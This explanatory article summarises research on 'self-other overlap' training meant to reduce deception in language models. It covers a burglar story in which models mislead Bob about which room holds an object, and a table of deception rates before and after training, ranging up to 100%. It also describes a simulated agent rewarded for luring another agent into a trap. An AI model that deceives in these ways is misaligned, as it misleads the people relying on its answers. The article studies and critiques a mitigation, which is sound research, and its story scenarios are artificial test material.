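*Self-other overlap* training is meant to change how a model represents others in relation to itself. Carauleanu and colleagues took the idea from neuroscience. Studies have found that brain responses to one's own distress and to other people's are more similar in unusually altruistic people and less similar in people with psychopathic traits.

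The training uses pairs of prompts. In one, the model wants to steal an object and has to suggest a room to itself. In the other, Bob wants to steal it and the model has to suggest a room to Bob. Each prompt produces a list of numbers, called activations, at a chosen layer of the network. Training adjusts the network to reduce

loss = average of (activation for self − activation for Bob)²

If two of these numbers were 0.8 and −0.2 for the first prompt and 0.2 and 0.4 for the second, both differences would be 0.6 in size and the loss would be 0.36. The loss would be zero if both prompts produced the same numbers.

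Carauleanu and colleagues trained three open models in this way and then counted deceptive answers in new versions of the burglar story. They also tested the models on a treasure-hunt story that was not part of the training. Before training, all three models had deceived Bob in that story almost every time.

| Model | Before training | With a request to be honest | After training | Treasure hunt, after training |
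|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 73.6% | 73.2% | 17.3% | 99.7% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 100% | 100% | 9.4% | 0% |
| CalmeRys-78B | 100% | 100% | 2.7% | 0% |

The training worked well in the original story, where asking for honesty had done almost nothing. Its effect carried over to the treasure hunt in the two larger models but not at all in the smallest. Scores on a general ability test changed little. Mistral and Gemma still answered every question about Bob's separate beliefs correctly, while CalmeRys's accuracy fell to 95%, so the models had not simply stopped distinguishing themselves from Bob.

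In a separate experiment, an agent in a simple simulated world earned a reward for luring another agent into a trap. Training for overlap made its behaviour resemble that of an agent with no reason to deceive, even though the reward for deception remained. The loss had a second term that kept the agent's movements close to its earlier ones so that it would not lose useful skills.

However, a model that represents itself and others similarly need not be concerned for others. The training loss has no term for what happens to Bob. If the model wants the valuable object and has to suggest a room to itself, it should name the room that contains the object. If it processes Bob's request in the same way, it will name the same room, which is also the honest answer. This resembles a sacrifice, since the model loses the object it wanted in the story, but the model could have reached that answer by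 treating Bob's question as its own, without considering whether Bob would be better off.

Overlap between self and other could also lead a model to misjudge anyone whose needs differ from its own, as self-reference does. Carauleanu and colleagues recognise that training must preserve useful distinctions between self and other. Their experiments covered only simple stories and a small simulated world.

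Researchers could separate concern from overlap by testing the trained models on cases where the best choice for Bob differs from the best choice for the model. For example, Bob might be allergic to the food that the model's character likes best, and the model would have to give up some of its own points to find him something else. A model that had only learned to treat Bob like itself would offer him the food he is allergic to, while one with concern and an accurate estimate of his needs would give up the points to find him a safe alternative.
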